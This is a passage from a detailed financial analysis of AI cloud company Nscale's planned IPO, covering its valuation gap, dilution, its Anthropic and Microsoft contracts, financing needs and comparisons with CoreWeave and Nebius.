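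The case against is that Nvidia can profit from an investment that would be bad for other investors. Suppose it invests $100 in a customer, which spends the money on chips that cost Nvidia $40 to make. If the customer could not have bought them otherwise, the investment brings Nvidia a $60 profit on the sale, so Nvidia makes money overall as long as its shares in the customer lose less than $60. A pension fund that bought the same shares would have no chip profit to offset a loss.

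The argument depends on whether the sale is an extra one. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same ones to another customer at the same profit, so an investment in Nscale would have to be justified by its own returns. Nvidia does not seem to rely on scarcity alone, however. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* attributes Nvidia's many investments largely to Huang's focus on ensuring strong demand for its chips. That aim has little to do with whether Nscale's shares are worth a particular price.

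Nvidia's $2 billion investment is modest next to the shares it holds in companies that buy its chips, which Stanciuc puts at around $99 billion. Nvidia also didn't have to decide what Nscale was worth, because the deal set its price at a discount to what public investors would pay in the IPO. In the same month, it bought non-voting stock in SB Energy, an energy developer preparing to list, on a similar basis, at 90% of the IPO price.

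Nvidia's money is better evidence about Nscale's ability to keep raising funds, which Huang's departure could affect. Dina, citing The Information, reports that venture investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals without him, and that the deals at Nscale and at Firmus, another AI data-centre company, depend on Nvidia keeping up its pace. The Information has also reported that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had tried to rein in Nvidia's riskiest bets. Nothing suggests that she has withdrawn support from Nscale, but Nvidia provided 60% of the company's latest financing and would be hard to replace.

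### From a private price to a public one

The price in a private round tends to reflect the views of the most optimistic investors, because the company needs only a few willing buyers. Investors who thought $14.6 billion was too much for Nscale could stay out without affecting the published valuation. In an IPO, their absence means fewer orders for the shares, and they can bet against the stock once trading begins.

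Some of those investors, such as the equipment makers and Aker, Nscale's partner in a Norwegian project, have other reasons to support the company. Citadel and Jane Street are financial firms, so their participation in the Series C is better evidence of Nscale's value, although nobody has published how much either paid.

Private investors also often get protections that IPO buyers do not. A common one is a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. If an investor pays $100 million for 1% of a company, the implied valuation is $10 billion. If the company later sells for $5 billion, an investor with this right can take back the full $100 million, while an ordinary 1% holding would fetch about $50 million. The protected share is worth more than an ordinary one, so applying its price to every share overstates the company's value.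 How much this affects the $14.6 billion valuation depends on the rights attached to Nscale's Series C shares.

Even with these reservations, the Series C is the best private evidence of what Nscale's shares are worth, because investors committed money at a stated price. But a comparison with an IPO valuation has to account for the shares Nscale will add. If Nscale sold IPO shares at the March price and raised the full $3 billion it reportedly wanted, the existing shares would still be worth $14.6 billion. The notes, converted at a 20% discount, would add shares worth $4.2 billion, and the IPO shares would add $3 billion, for a total of $21.8 billion.

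The Series C investors would break even at a listing valuation of $21.8 billion, including the money raised in the IPO, or $18.8 billion excluding it. The higher figure is almost 50% above the March valuation of $14.6 billion. Both break-even figures would be $2 billion higher if the $14.6 billion was a pre-money valuation, and any other shares Nscale has issued since March, or will issue for Nvidia's warrants, could raise them further.

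## The valuation Nscale sought and the range investors proposed

Nscale hoped to list at a valuation of about $30 billion or more. In October 2026, some investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. That range is the most direct evidence so far of what IPO investors might pay, but it comes from unnamed people describing private conversations.

### How the target moved

Investment banks had earlier proposed a target of about $25 billion, according to 钛媒体's *AI云服务商Nscale推进IPO计划*, a Chinese news flash from 31 July. Nscale was already meeting potential investors and planned an investor day in New York the following week. Banks that want a role in an IPO have a reason to name a high figure, so $25 billion may have been more than they expected funds to pay.

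In August, Bloomberg's sources put the size of Nscale's share sale at up to $3 billion (PYMNTS, *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*, 2026) but did not specify a target valuation (SiliconANGLE, *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic signed its contract on 26 August, and by late September the press was writing about a valuation of up to $35 billion. Stanciuc wrote that the filing was "reported to seek" that much, but the filing left the price and share count blank, so the figure can't have originated there. The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026) links it to FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's finance blog, which said the "mooted" valuation looked heroic. The blog may have been commenting on a figure that was already circulating.

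Later accounts put management's target at about $30 billion (October) and above $30 billion (December). All three accounts are consistent with a target between $30 billion and $35 billion. If the target was in that range, it rose by 20% to 40% after July, while the value of Nscale's contracts doubled.

### Where the investors' range came from

Bloomberg published the range on 18 October, before 东方财富网 reported it on 4 December alongside news of the delay. 张, in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, credits Bloomberg with both the range and the $30 billion target. The October date is consistent with 东方财富网's *AI云企业Nscale IPO估值遭遇投资者反对* (2026), a one-line flash about investors urging Nscale to lower its $30 billion target. It appeared at 5:18 a.m. on 19 October in Beijing, which was the afternoon of Sunday 18 October in New York.

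钛媒体's *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对* has the clearest account of the sourcing. People familiar with the matter said a group of investors had recently suggested $16 billion to $19 billion as a valuation buyers would accept more easily. One reason was the failed IPO of Firmus, an Australian AI data-centre company. The article doesn't identify the investors or give their number or the number of shares they wanted. Nscale had not started its roadshow, was still answering the SEC's comments on its prospectus and had made no final decision.

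Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. now財經's *AI丨Nscale IPO估值據報遭投資者反對* (2026) reports that some investors called the range reasonable, which is different from thinking shares would sell more easily in that range. An investor might predict that other funds would accept $19 billion but think Nscale is worth $25 billion. 钛媒体 went further in the headline of its flash, reporting that investors would buy only if Nscale halved its target. The range is actually 37% to 47% below $30 billion.

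US rules let a company and its banks discuss a planned IPO with large institutions before the roadshow, without the institutions committing to buy shares. The institutions have a reason to name low prices, because they will pay less if the company believes them. The company has a reason to let high figures circulate, because a fund that has heard $35 billion may see $28 billion as a bargain. The target and the range could therefore both be opening positions in a negotiation.

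Haggling probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the valuation Nscale sought and the range investors proposed. Funds commonly expect IPO shares to be priced perhaps 10% to 15% below where they think the shares will trade, as a reward for buying an untested stock. These investors wanted about three times that discount, so they seem to have also disagreed with management about the business or the market.

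The range can't show whether Nscale could have sold $3 billion of shares at those valuations. Suppose ten funds would each buy $100 million of shares at a valuation of $19 billion. Nscale would have $1 billion of orders and need another $2 billion from funds that might buy only at a valuation of $14 billion. Alternatively, other funds might have been willing to buy at $25 billion but not said so. An order book would have revealed either situation, but Nscale never opened one.

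The conversations also took place just after CoreWeave had lost about a quarter of its market value in a week, according to 张, so investors' fear that week may explain some of the gap. By 6 December the range was seven weeks old. Nscale had since published its third-quarter estimates, which may have helped its valuation, but shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen sharply again in November, which probably hurt it.

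### How much of the company $3 billion would buy

Some reports confuse Nscale's valuation with the size of its share sale. Lee (2026), in *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*, writes that Nscale is planning a "US$35 billion initial public offering", more than ten times the $3 billion it reportedly hoped to raise.

Together, the two numbers determine how much of the company Nscale has to sell. The table assumes the valuation includes the $3 billion from the IPO and the convertible notes turn into shares at a 20% discount up to the $30 billion cap.

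| Valuation at listing | Sold in the IPO for $3 billion | Issued to noteholders | Left for existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| $30 billion | 10% | 14% | 76% |
| $19 billion | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| $16 billion | 19% | 26% | 55% |

Existing shareholders would give up about a quarter of the company for the $3 billion and the note money at a $30 billion valuation, and almost half at $16 billion. Nscale could limit the dilution by selling fewer shares, but selling only 10% of the company at $16 billion would raise $1.6 billion, little more than half of what it wanted.

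### What the valuations imply about revenue

The revenue multiple at any of these valuations depends heavily on which revenue an investor uses.

| Measure of yearly revenue | Amount | At $16 billion | At $19 billion | At $30 billion | At $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, doubled | $281 million | 57 | 68 | 107 | 124 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $668 million | 24 | 28 | 45 | 52 |
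| Rough estimate for the 50,000 GPUs running in November | $1.3 billion | 12 | 15 | 23 | 27 |
| Nscale's illustration for its signed contracts | $18.1 billion | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

张 uses the first-half figures, the latest accounts available in October, and treats the multiple of 107 as a sign of a bubble. Four weeks later, the third-quarter estimates lowered the multiple to 45 at the same valuation. The later figure is a better guide to the current business, though it is still extremely high for a company whose direct costs exceeded its revenue in the first half.

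The investors who suggested $16 billion to $19 billion may not have seen the third-quarter estimates either. They knew that Nscale was opening data centres and presumably expected revenue to rise, so they would offer more after seeing the estimates only if growth had been faster than they expected.

Nscale preferred to point investors to its signed contracts. Stanciuc reported that in September Nscale told investors it could produce yearly revenue of about $18.1 billion and adjusted earnings of around $13.6 billion, but described the figures as illustrative rather than formal guidance. Even a $35 billion valuation looks low against that revenue, but Nscale still has to build most of the data centres that would produce it.

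### Whether the range is a rise on March

A valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion is 10% to 30% above Nscale's $14.6 billion valuation in its March Series C. 张 calls it only slightly higher. Someone who bought shares in March would probably lose money at that valuation.

The reason is the notes, which will become new shares. If the $14.6 billion was post-money, adding the $3.36 billion of notes at face value brings the total to about $18 billion, which is within the investors' range even if the value of a share doesn't rise. The discount on the notes raises the break-even point further, as does the $3 billion from the IPO if the valuation includes it.

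None of the accounts of the range specifies whether it includes the IPO proceeds, so the next table shows both possibilities, again with a 20% discount on the notes.

| Valuation at listing | Change from $14.6 billion | Change per March share if the valuation excludes IPO money | Change per March share if it includes IPO money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | +10% | −19% | −40% |
| $19 billion | +30% | +1% | −19% |
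| $25 billion | +71% | +42% | +22% |
| $30 billion | +105% | +77% | +56% |

Investors who bought in March would gain only at the very top of the proposed range, and by about 1%. Nscale did not specify in its announcement whether the $14.6 billion valuation was pre-money. If it was, these investors would lose money even at the top of the range.

This would make the listing a down round, a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous round. Some private investors negotiate the right to extra shares in a down round, which reduces the founder's and employees' ownership stakes. The Series C terms would show whether Nscale's investors have this right.

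张 also expects a listing in this range to be much worse than the September investors had hoped. They would miss out on any gain they expected from a valuation above the $30 billion cap, but below the cap the discount protects their paper gain, so the March shareholders would bear most of the loss from a low price.

### Why the valuations are so far apart

An investor willing to buy shares at a $30 billion valuation would first cite Nscale's rapid growth and its take-or-pay contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. Nscale has also arranged to buy about 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs to serve its customers, according to Stanciuc.

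Power could be worth even more than the chips. Nscale planned to install 23,040 GPUs for Microsoft at Loughton, near London. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* on 18 October that grid officials had told the company they could not supply enough electricity until the 2030s, and that Microsoft had ended the agreement. The same shortage makes a site that does have power more valuable. Nscale expects up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028, 40 times the 50 megawatts it first planned for Loughton. If that power arrives on time, customers without other options may pay a lot for it.

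Sceptics point out that little of Nscale's contracted capacity exists yet. By 张's count, about 4% of it was running at the time of the September filing, mostly in space Nscale leased from others. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant" despite its rapid growth and large backlog.

Loughton accounts for only about 5% of Nscale's active and contracted GPUs, so its loss is small in itself. Nscale told The Telegraph that the grid problem did not affect its other Microsoft contracts and that it was looking for alternative power for the site. A buyer would worry more about whether other sites will have similar problems and how much more capacity Microsoft wants. In early November, Lee relayed a report that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to lease more capacity at a data centre in Texas. An unused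 option doesn't reduce signed contracts, but it removes some of the further growth an optimistic buyer might have expected.

Sources also disagree about who Nscale's largest customer was. 张 cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales last year, and that Nscale played down the relationship in its IPO materials. That share matches the 73% of 2025 revenue that came from the largest customer, which 金融界 had identified as Microsoft, so the two identifications can't both be right. If the customer was ByteDance, Nscale's early revenue is weaker evidence of its ability to serve Microsoft, and that revenue carried a political risk because the US restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips.

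The contracts may also be less profitable than their size suggests. Nscale's illustrative figures imply that adjusted earnings would be about 75% of revenue, but adjusted earnings usually leave out interest, tax and depreciation, and so exclude most of the cost of chips and buildings. At that margin, the $44.6 billion Anthropic contract would produce about $33.5 billion of adjusted earnings over six years, while the campus needs at least $30 billion of funding. That would leave at most about $3.5 billion for interest, enough for a little over two years of payments on a hypothetical $20 billion of debt at 8%.

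On these assumptions, most of the profit for shareholders would have to come after the contract ends, from renewing it or renting the site to someone else. The margin at Monarch could also differ from the company-wide figure, and each percentage point of difference is worth about $450 million over the life of the contract.

Debt makes the value of the shares very sensitive to such assumptions. If Nscale reaches its illustrative $13.6 billion of yearly earnings at the end of 2029, and investors value the whole business at nine times earnings, it would be worth $122 billion. With $70 billion of debt, $52 billion would be left for shareholders. That much debt is plausible because the Anthropic campus needs at least $30 billion and accounts for about a third of the contracted power. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $30 billion today for shares worth $52 billion then.

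If investors value the business at 7.5 times earnings instead, it is worth $102 billion, and the shareholders' part falls to $32 billion, or about $18.5 billion today. That 17% cut in the value of the business would move the shares from management's target into the investors' range. If Nscale reached the same earnings a year late, today's value would drop from $30 billion to about $25 billion even at nine times earnings, before counting another year of interest or any new shares Nscale had to sell to cover it.

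## Whether the contracted data centres can be built and paid for

Nscale had $105.8 billion of contracts in November, but only $6.4 billion of that was for capacity already in service. Anthropic's contract for the Monarch campus in West Virginia accounts for up to $44.6 billion, or 42% of the total. The remaining $55 billion, approximately, depends on capacity that Nscale has yet to deliver to Microsoft and other customers.

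In September, The Information argued that Nscale's unbuilt data centres undercut its case for a $35 billion valuation. Nscale has opened sites since then, but its contracts have also grown. The Next Web reported in August that about 25,000 of Nscale's nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips were running, or 9%. By November, 50,000 of 461,000 were running, or 11%, and the number left to install had risen from about 264,000 to 411,000.

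### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's payments would average about $7.4 billion a year over six years, 11 times Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue. There is little doubt that the contract exists, because both companies have disclosed it in documents that expose them to lawsuits if they mislead investors. Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*, reports that Anthropic's own prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale.

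The contract's conditions are more of a worry. Nscale could lose the contract if it misses certain milestones or then fails to supply computing power continuously to a strict standard, according to Bloomberg's account of the September filing, which 华尔街见闻 relayed. When Nscale filed, no lender or investor had made a binding commitment to finance the project. A lack of money may not itself break the contract, but Nscale would soon miss a milestone if it couldn't pay builders or buy chips.

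The take-or-pay terms don't protect Nscale against late delivery or unreliable power. If Anthropic finds in 2030 that it needs only half of the finished capacity, it still owes the full rent, roughly $620 million a month. But if Nscale delivers a year late, Anthropic owes nothing for that year and may be able to end the contract. It may also be able to do so if the campus opens on time but the power keeps failing.

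A missed milestone would hurt Nscale most if rents for AI chips had fallen by then. Anthropic could rent more cheaply elsewhere, or threaten to leave unless Nscale lowered its price. If capacity were still scarce, Anthropic would have good reason to wait a few months. 华尔街见闻 reported in a September headline that Anthropic had secured $517 billion of computing capacity in 11 months, so for now it seems to want all the capacity it can get. But Nscale's contract is less than a tenth of that, and Anthropic could manage without Monarch. Nscale's shareholders also depend on Anthropic earning enough to pay all its suppliers.

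The share of the $44.6 billion that an investor should count depends heavily on how far apart the milestones are and how long Nscale has to fix a missed one. A contract that gave Nscale six months to do so would be worth much more to shareholders than one that Anthropic could end after 30 days.

### Monarch's power supply and missing tenants

Nscale (2026) called the campus "America's First State-Certified AI Microgrid" when it bought the site in March. A microgrid is a local electricity network that has its own power supply and can run without the public grid. This should spare Nscale a long wait for a grid connection, but it has to obtain generators and fuel and run what amounts to a large power station. A fault there could interrupt the continuous supply that Anthropic's contract requires.

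Microsoft dropped its plan to rent capacity at Monarch after reviewing its data-centre portfolio, and Google turned down the same capacity after examining its own investment plans, according to a Semafor report relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese website. According to the report, neither company rejected Monarch because of a fault there. But companies usually cut the projects they like least first, so the two refusals are slight evidence against Monarch.

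Anthropic took about a third of the 1.35 gigawatts that Microsoft had considered. At the end of August, Nscale had 1,370 megawatts active or under contract across all its sites. Even if all of that had been at Monarch, 630 of the 2,000 megawatts planned there by the first half of 2028 would have had no customer. The true figure is higher, because Microsoft's contracts are for other sites. The 2 gigawatts is Nscale's plan for the campus, and Anthropic has agreed to rent less than a quarter of it.

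### How Nscale lost Microsoft at Loughton

Nscale has already lost one signed contract because it could not get a site ready. Microsoft had agreed to rent capacity at a planned £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex. Its opening slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. In March 2026 a Guardian investigation found the site was still a scaffolding yard, according to The Stack's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Nscale's product chief.

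Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90-megawatt grid connection, but National Grid could not connect the site in time, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. In July, Nscale was reportedly talking to Bloom Energy about fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel through a chemical reaction. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explained that the cells could have powered the site until the grid connection arrived. Microsoft pulled out three months later, while Nscale was still looking for another source of power.

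Microsoft declined to comment on its withdrawal and Reuters gave no reason for it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). The lack of power is the obvious explanation, but it is unconfirmed. The site lost its only publicly announced customer. Nscale called its relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term" and said it remained committed to Loughton, Wheatley reported.

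Loughton was one of four projects in a Microsoft deal for about 200,000 GPUs, reportedly worth $24 billion. Its proportional share would be about $2.8 billion, less than 3% of Nscale's contracts. Nscale's contract total still rose by $2.4 billion between the end of August and mid-November, so new business must have more than made up for any loss from the cancellation.

Microsoft's other decisions this year matter more to a buyer of the shares. In April and May it agreed to take more capacity in Norway and Portugal. Since then it has dropped its plans for Monarch, left Loughton and reportedly passed up an option on more space in Texas. Each of these later decisions may have its own explanation, but together they suggest that Microsoft wants less new capacity from Nscale than it did in the spring. It remains bound by its other contracts as long as Nscale delivers.

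### What Nscale has opened, and what is late

The best evidence that Nscale can deliver is the capacity it opened this year in Norway and Portugal. *Nscale* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company has already deployed more than 12,600 Nvidia chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal. If all of them were running at the end of August, they made up about half of Nscale's working chips. In May, Nscale announced that it would install more than 66,000 newer chips there for Microsoft from late 2027 and invest another €230 million in the project. Microsoft is unlikely to have ordered five times as many chips if the first installation had gone badly.

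But another company, Start Campus, develops the Sines site, and most of the data centres Nscale was running in August were also shared sites. Installing chips in a landlord's building is much easier than constructing a campus with its own power station.

Nscale's record in Norway is mixed. Microsoft expanded its lease at Nscale's Narvik campus in April, having already committed $6.2 billion to the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Nscale had first discussed capacity there with OpenAI, but they never reached an agreement. In October, Wheatley relayed reports that construction at a Norwegian site had faced cooling-system leaks, regulatory obstacles and a fire.

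Nscale's reply to The Telegraph, as Wheatley quotes it, covers Microsoft and Loughton but not the problems in Norway. It is also unclear how much delay those problems caused. Leaks are common in new liquid-cooled data centres, and repairs may take only weeks. The leaks would matter more if they came from a design that Nscale plans to reuse, because Nvidia's newest systems also depend on liquid cooling.

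New customers replaced the original ones at both Narvik and Monarch. 华尔街见闻 reports that Google also plans to take OpenAI's place in a British project. Customers still seem willing to take over a site if they believe it will have power. Nscale therefore depends less on any one customer than its contract list suggests, though a replacement may take less capacity, as Anthropic did at Monarch.

Texas may be the most important project for revenue over the next year. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) reported that Nscale would install around 104,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft at a site of up to 240 megawatts, opening in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August, Nscale had no data centre running in the United States. It added about 25,000 chips across all its sites between then and 12 November, so at most about 24% of the Texas chips could have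 been running by that date, six weeks after the third quarter ended.

Wheatley wrote in October that the Texas project was still believed to be on track. That could be true if Nscale always meant to fill the building in stages, or if it had agreed a later date with Microsoft. Either way, most of the revenue has yet to start. At the rough rate Nscale earned per chip in the third quarter, 104,000 chips would bring in about $2.8 billion a year, four times its annualized revenue. Each quarter of delay would delay about $700 million of revenue.

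### The missing $30 billion

Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for the Anthropic campus. AI capacity commonly costs $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips, which implies $18 billion to $28 billion for Anthropic's 460 megawatts. The $30 billion is therefore plausible for Anthropic's part of the campus and its power supply, but far too little for the full 2 gigawatts. Building the remaining 1.5 gigawatts would probably take another $60 billion or more.

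An IPO of $3 billion would supply a tenth of the $30 billion Monarch needs. According to Rijo, Nscale plans to use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", which include data centres, technology and running costs. It has not reserved them for Monarch. If Nscale spent all the proceeds on the campus, together with the $3.58 billion of cash it held in September and the $1 billion due from Nvidia in November, it would cover about a quarter of the $30 billion and have nothing left for its operating losses or its sites in Texas, Norway and Portugal.

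Nscale has little time to raise the rest. To have Anthropic's capacity ready by the end of June 2028, it would have to raise and spend an average of about $1.7 billion a month from the start of 2027. It has raised about $6.6 billion from shares and convertible notes in the past two years. The average overstates the spending needed in the early months, because the chips are the largest cost and arrive near the end. But suppliers want firm orders well before delivery, and a chip maker with other customers has little reason to reserve chips for a buyer without financing.

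### Borrowing against contracts and chips

Neoclouds borrow most of the money for projects like this. They often set up a separate company to own a project's chips and hold the customer's contract. Lenders advance money in stages as the equipment arrives. Once the site is running, the customer's rent covers operating costs first, then interest and repayments, and the parent company gets what is left. If the project company defaults, the lenders can take the chips and try to keep collecting the rent.

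Suppose a project costs $1 billion, the customer pays $300 million a year for five years, and running costs are $60 million a year. That leaves $240 million a year to repay lenders. At 9% interest, repaying an $800 million loan over the five years takes about $206 million a year, leaving $34 million to spare. Repaying a loan for the full $1 billion would take about $257 million a year, which is more than the project has left after running costs. With the $800 million loan, the owner has to put in the other $200 million.

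Lenders usually want the owner to spend its own money first. Construction often costs more than planned, and an unfinished data centre earns no rent and is hard to sell. If the owner's $200 million is already in the project, the owner takes the first loss when something goes wrong and has a strong reason to finish the work.

Nscale already has a GPU-backed loan for hardware, project financing for Narvik, and a revolving credit facility that it can draw on and repay as needed, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. None of these was meant to pay for Monarch. The IPO would raise equity, which Nscale would never have to repay and could use to persuade lenders to provide more.

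How much a $3 billion IPO would help Monarch therefore depends on how much lenders would add. Under an early financing plan in April 2025, Nscale was seeking $1.8 billion of private credit alongside $900 million of preferred equity and convertible shares, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*. Lenders would have supplied two thirds of the money. The table applies this cautious split, and two in which lenders supply a larger share, to the $30 billion.

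| Share of the cost that lenders supply | Money Nscale must find itself | Share of that from a $3 billion IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3 billion | all |
| 80% | $6 billion | half |
| Two thirds | $10 billion | 30% |

An IPO that covers a tenth of the cost could therefore cover all of the part Nscale must fund itself if lenders were very generous. They may not be, because Anthropic is a much younger company than Microsoft and has made very large commitments to its suppliers. Monarch is also bigger than anything Nscale has built, which alone might lead lenders to ask for more equity.

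The Anthropic contract creates a further problem. Lenders want a firm contract before they commit money, but this one stays firm only if Nscale builds on time, which it can't do without their loans. Nscale can solve this by using equity to pay for the early stages, or by having a financially stronger company promise to pay if Nscale does not. Nvidia already supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations in this second way, according to 华尔街见闻, but that is less than 3% of what the Anthropic campus needs.

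The article also cites the research firm Redburn, which considers heavy dependence on debt normal for AI infrastructure companies and links their revenue growth closely to the availability of finance. A bad year in credit markets could therefore reduce Nscale's revenue even if customers still wanted all its chips.

Nscale has so far said that it will raise more capital to pay for the data centres, but a binding loan for Monarch would be much stronger evidence that it can. Before committing, a lender would normally read the full contract, including the milestone dates and termination terms, and send its own engineers to inspect the site. Buyers of the shares can't do that, but they could learn a good deal from how much a lender would lend and how much of its own money Nscale had to put in first.

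## How other AI cloud companies were priced and have traded

Nscale has no market price yet, but several of its competitors do. The closest precedent is CoreWeave, which went public in March 2025 with the same three lead banks and an early valuation target of $35 billion. It also faced similar doubts about its dependence on Microsoft.

### CoreWeave's IPO

CoreWeave also started as a cryptocurrency miner. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs in 32 data centres, five times as many chips as Nscale was running in November 2026. Its 2024 revenue was $1.92 billion, up 737% in a year, and its net loss was $863 million, according to NBC Connecticut's *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave closes flat at $40 after biggest U.S. tech IPO* (2025). Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue.

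CoreWeave published its prospectus on 3 March 2025. It had hoped to raise up to $4 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator CoreWeave files for $2.7B IPO* (2025). It began its roadshow on 20 March with a price range of $47 to $55 a share. A week later it sold fewer shares than planned, at a price well below that range.

| Stage (2025) | Shares | Price per share | Money raised | Valuation |
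|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early target | not given | not given | up to $4 billion | $35 billion |
| Proposal of 20 March | 49 million | $47 to $55 | $2.3 billion to $2.7 billion | $29.1 billion at the midpoint |
| Final terms of 27 March | 37.5 million | $40 | $1.5 billion | $23 billion |

CoreWeave cut its IPO price by 22% and the money raised by 40%, measured from the middle of the proposed range. The final price and share count are from CoreWeave (2025). The proposed terms are from its launch announcement, which *CoreWeave Launches 49M Share IPO* (2025) reproduces. Renaissance Capital (2025), which tracks IPOs, calculated the midpoint valuation.

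Some reports, including SiliconANGLE (2025), put the final valuation at $19 billion, based only on the roughly 475 million shares that existed. The $23 billion valuation is fully diluted, which means it also includes shares that employees and others had a right to receive, for a total of about 575 million. If the $16 billion to $19 billion that investors suggested for Nscale in October excludes such rights, the fully diluted valuation would be higher.

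Nvidia placed a $250 million order at the $40 price, according to Wang in *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave downsizes US IPO*. This was a sixth of the sale, so other investors bought $1.25 billion of shares, less than a third of what CoreWeave had first hoped to raise. Without Nvidia's order, CoreWeave might have had to cut the price further. Nvidia was already a shareholder, CoreWeave's main supplier and a customer that had paid it $320 million. OpenAI bought $350 million of shares in a separate private sale alongside the IPO.

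Wang reports that investors worried about CoreWeave's long-term growth, its financial risks and the amount of money it needed to build, and that Microsoft might change its data-centre plans. They seemed comfortable with CoreWeave's debt of about $8 billion because they thought the business produced enough cash. By autumn 2026, debt had become the main complaint about neoclouds.

CoreWeave's timing was also poor, because the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, had fallen 10% since the start of the year. The company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed the wider economy but admitted that CoreWeave had to "rightsize the transaction for where the buying interest was".

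CoreWeave's shares opened at $39 on 28 March and closed at $40, while the Nasdaq fell 2.7%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave valued at $23 billion in muted Nasdaq debut*. A flat first day in a falling market suggests that the banks priced the offering about right, although Nvidia's order left them fewer shares to sell to other investors.

### From $40 to $187 and back

CoreWeave's shares slipped from about $40 to about $37 on their second day of trading, then rose 42% on the third, to $52.57, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares soar past IPO price on third trading day*. By 6 June they were at about $145. The Daily Upside reported that they peaked at $187 on 20 June, more than four and a half times the IPO price.

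Many analysts thought the rise made little sense. On 6 June the average analyst price target was $72.61, half the market price, and only three of the 19 analysts covering the company rated it a "buy", according to Fortune (2025). Nick Del Deo of the research firm MoffettNathanson told the magazine that "nothing from a fundamental perspective" supported a change of that size.

The small supply of tradable shares may have helped raise the price. CoreWeave had sold only about 8% of its shares in the IPO, and lock-ups usually keep early investors from selling at first. With so few shares available, a moderate number of eager buyers can raise the price a lot.

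On 20 November 2026, CoreWeave fell below its $40 IPO price during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026). The shares were then down 79% from their peak, and investors who had held them since the IPO had no gain after almost 20 months.

CoreWeave's history partly supports accepting a low offer price. Its existing shareholders gave up about 8% of the company at $40 a share and kept the rest, which soon became worth far more. A higher share price also lets a company sell fewer shares to raise the same amount later. But CoreWeave could manage with raising $1.5 billion instead of $4 billion because it already had a large business to borrow against. A cut of that size would make it much harder for Nscale to build its Anthropic campus.

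CoreWeave's first-day price was also a poor guide to later ones. Within three months, its shares had traded at both $37 and $187. Its business can't have changed nearly as much as its price in that time, so how well Nscale's shares do on their first day would mainly reflect investors' mood that week.

### Nebius and the autumn sell-off

Nebius, the former Dutch parent of the Russian search engine Yandex, was already listed on Nasdaq, which suspended trading in its shares in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The company sold its Russian businesses in 2024, changed its name and resumed trading that October with its existing shareholders.

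Nebius sold no new shares when it returned to the market, so it needed no price range or order book, and trading on the exchange set its price from the start. Its return therefore can't show how large a discount investors want in a neocloud IPO, but its share price shows how the market's opinion of the industry changes from day to day.

That opinion was still favourable in the summer of 2026. In late August, CoreWeave was up 20% for the year and Nebius had been up as much as 150%, though both had started to fall, according to 中财网's *AI云新贵Lambda洽谈30亿融资 估值将达120亿备战IPO* (2026). By 6 November, both had lost about half their value in a month, according to Thoelcke's *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (2026).

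Most of the changes in the next table are from reports published during trading, so the closing figures may differ.

| Date (2026) | CoreWeave | Nebius | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | −7% | −6% | Investors sell companies that borrow to build AI data centres |
| 26 October | −4.1% | −5% | Doubts about debt, and a warning from Elon Musk |
| 30 October | −11% | −9% | Spending signals from Microsoft and Alphabet |
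| 11 November | over +24% | not given | CoreWeave's third-quarter results |
| 12 November | −16.8% | −14% | Nebius's results; Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia |
| 20 November | up to −10% | not given | CoreWeave falls below its IPO price |
| 24 November | −14% | −13% | A one-day rally reverses |
| 4 December | over −10% | over −10% | No cause given |

Press reports first attributed the falls in neocloud shares to debt. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, reported that on 8 October neoclouds and Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily for AI data centres, fell while other cloud software companies barely moved. Ten days later Voss (2026), in *Coreweave, Iren, Nebius brechen ein*, also linked the falls to high debts and doubts about the companies' financial stability.

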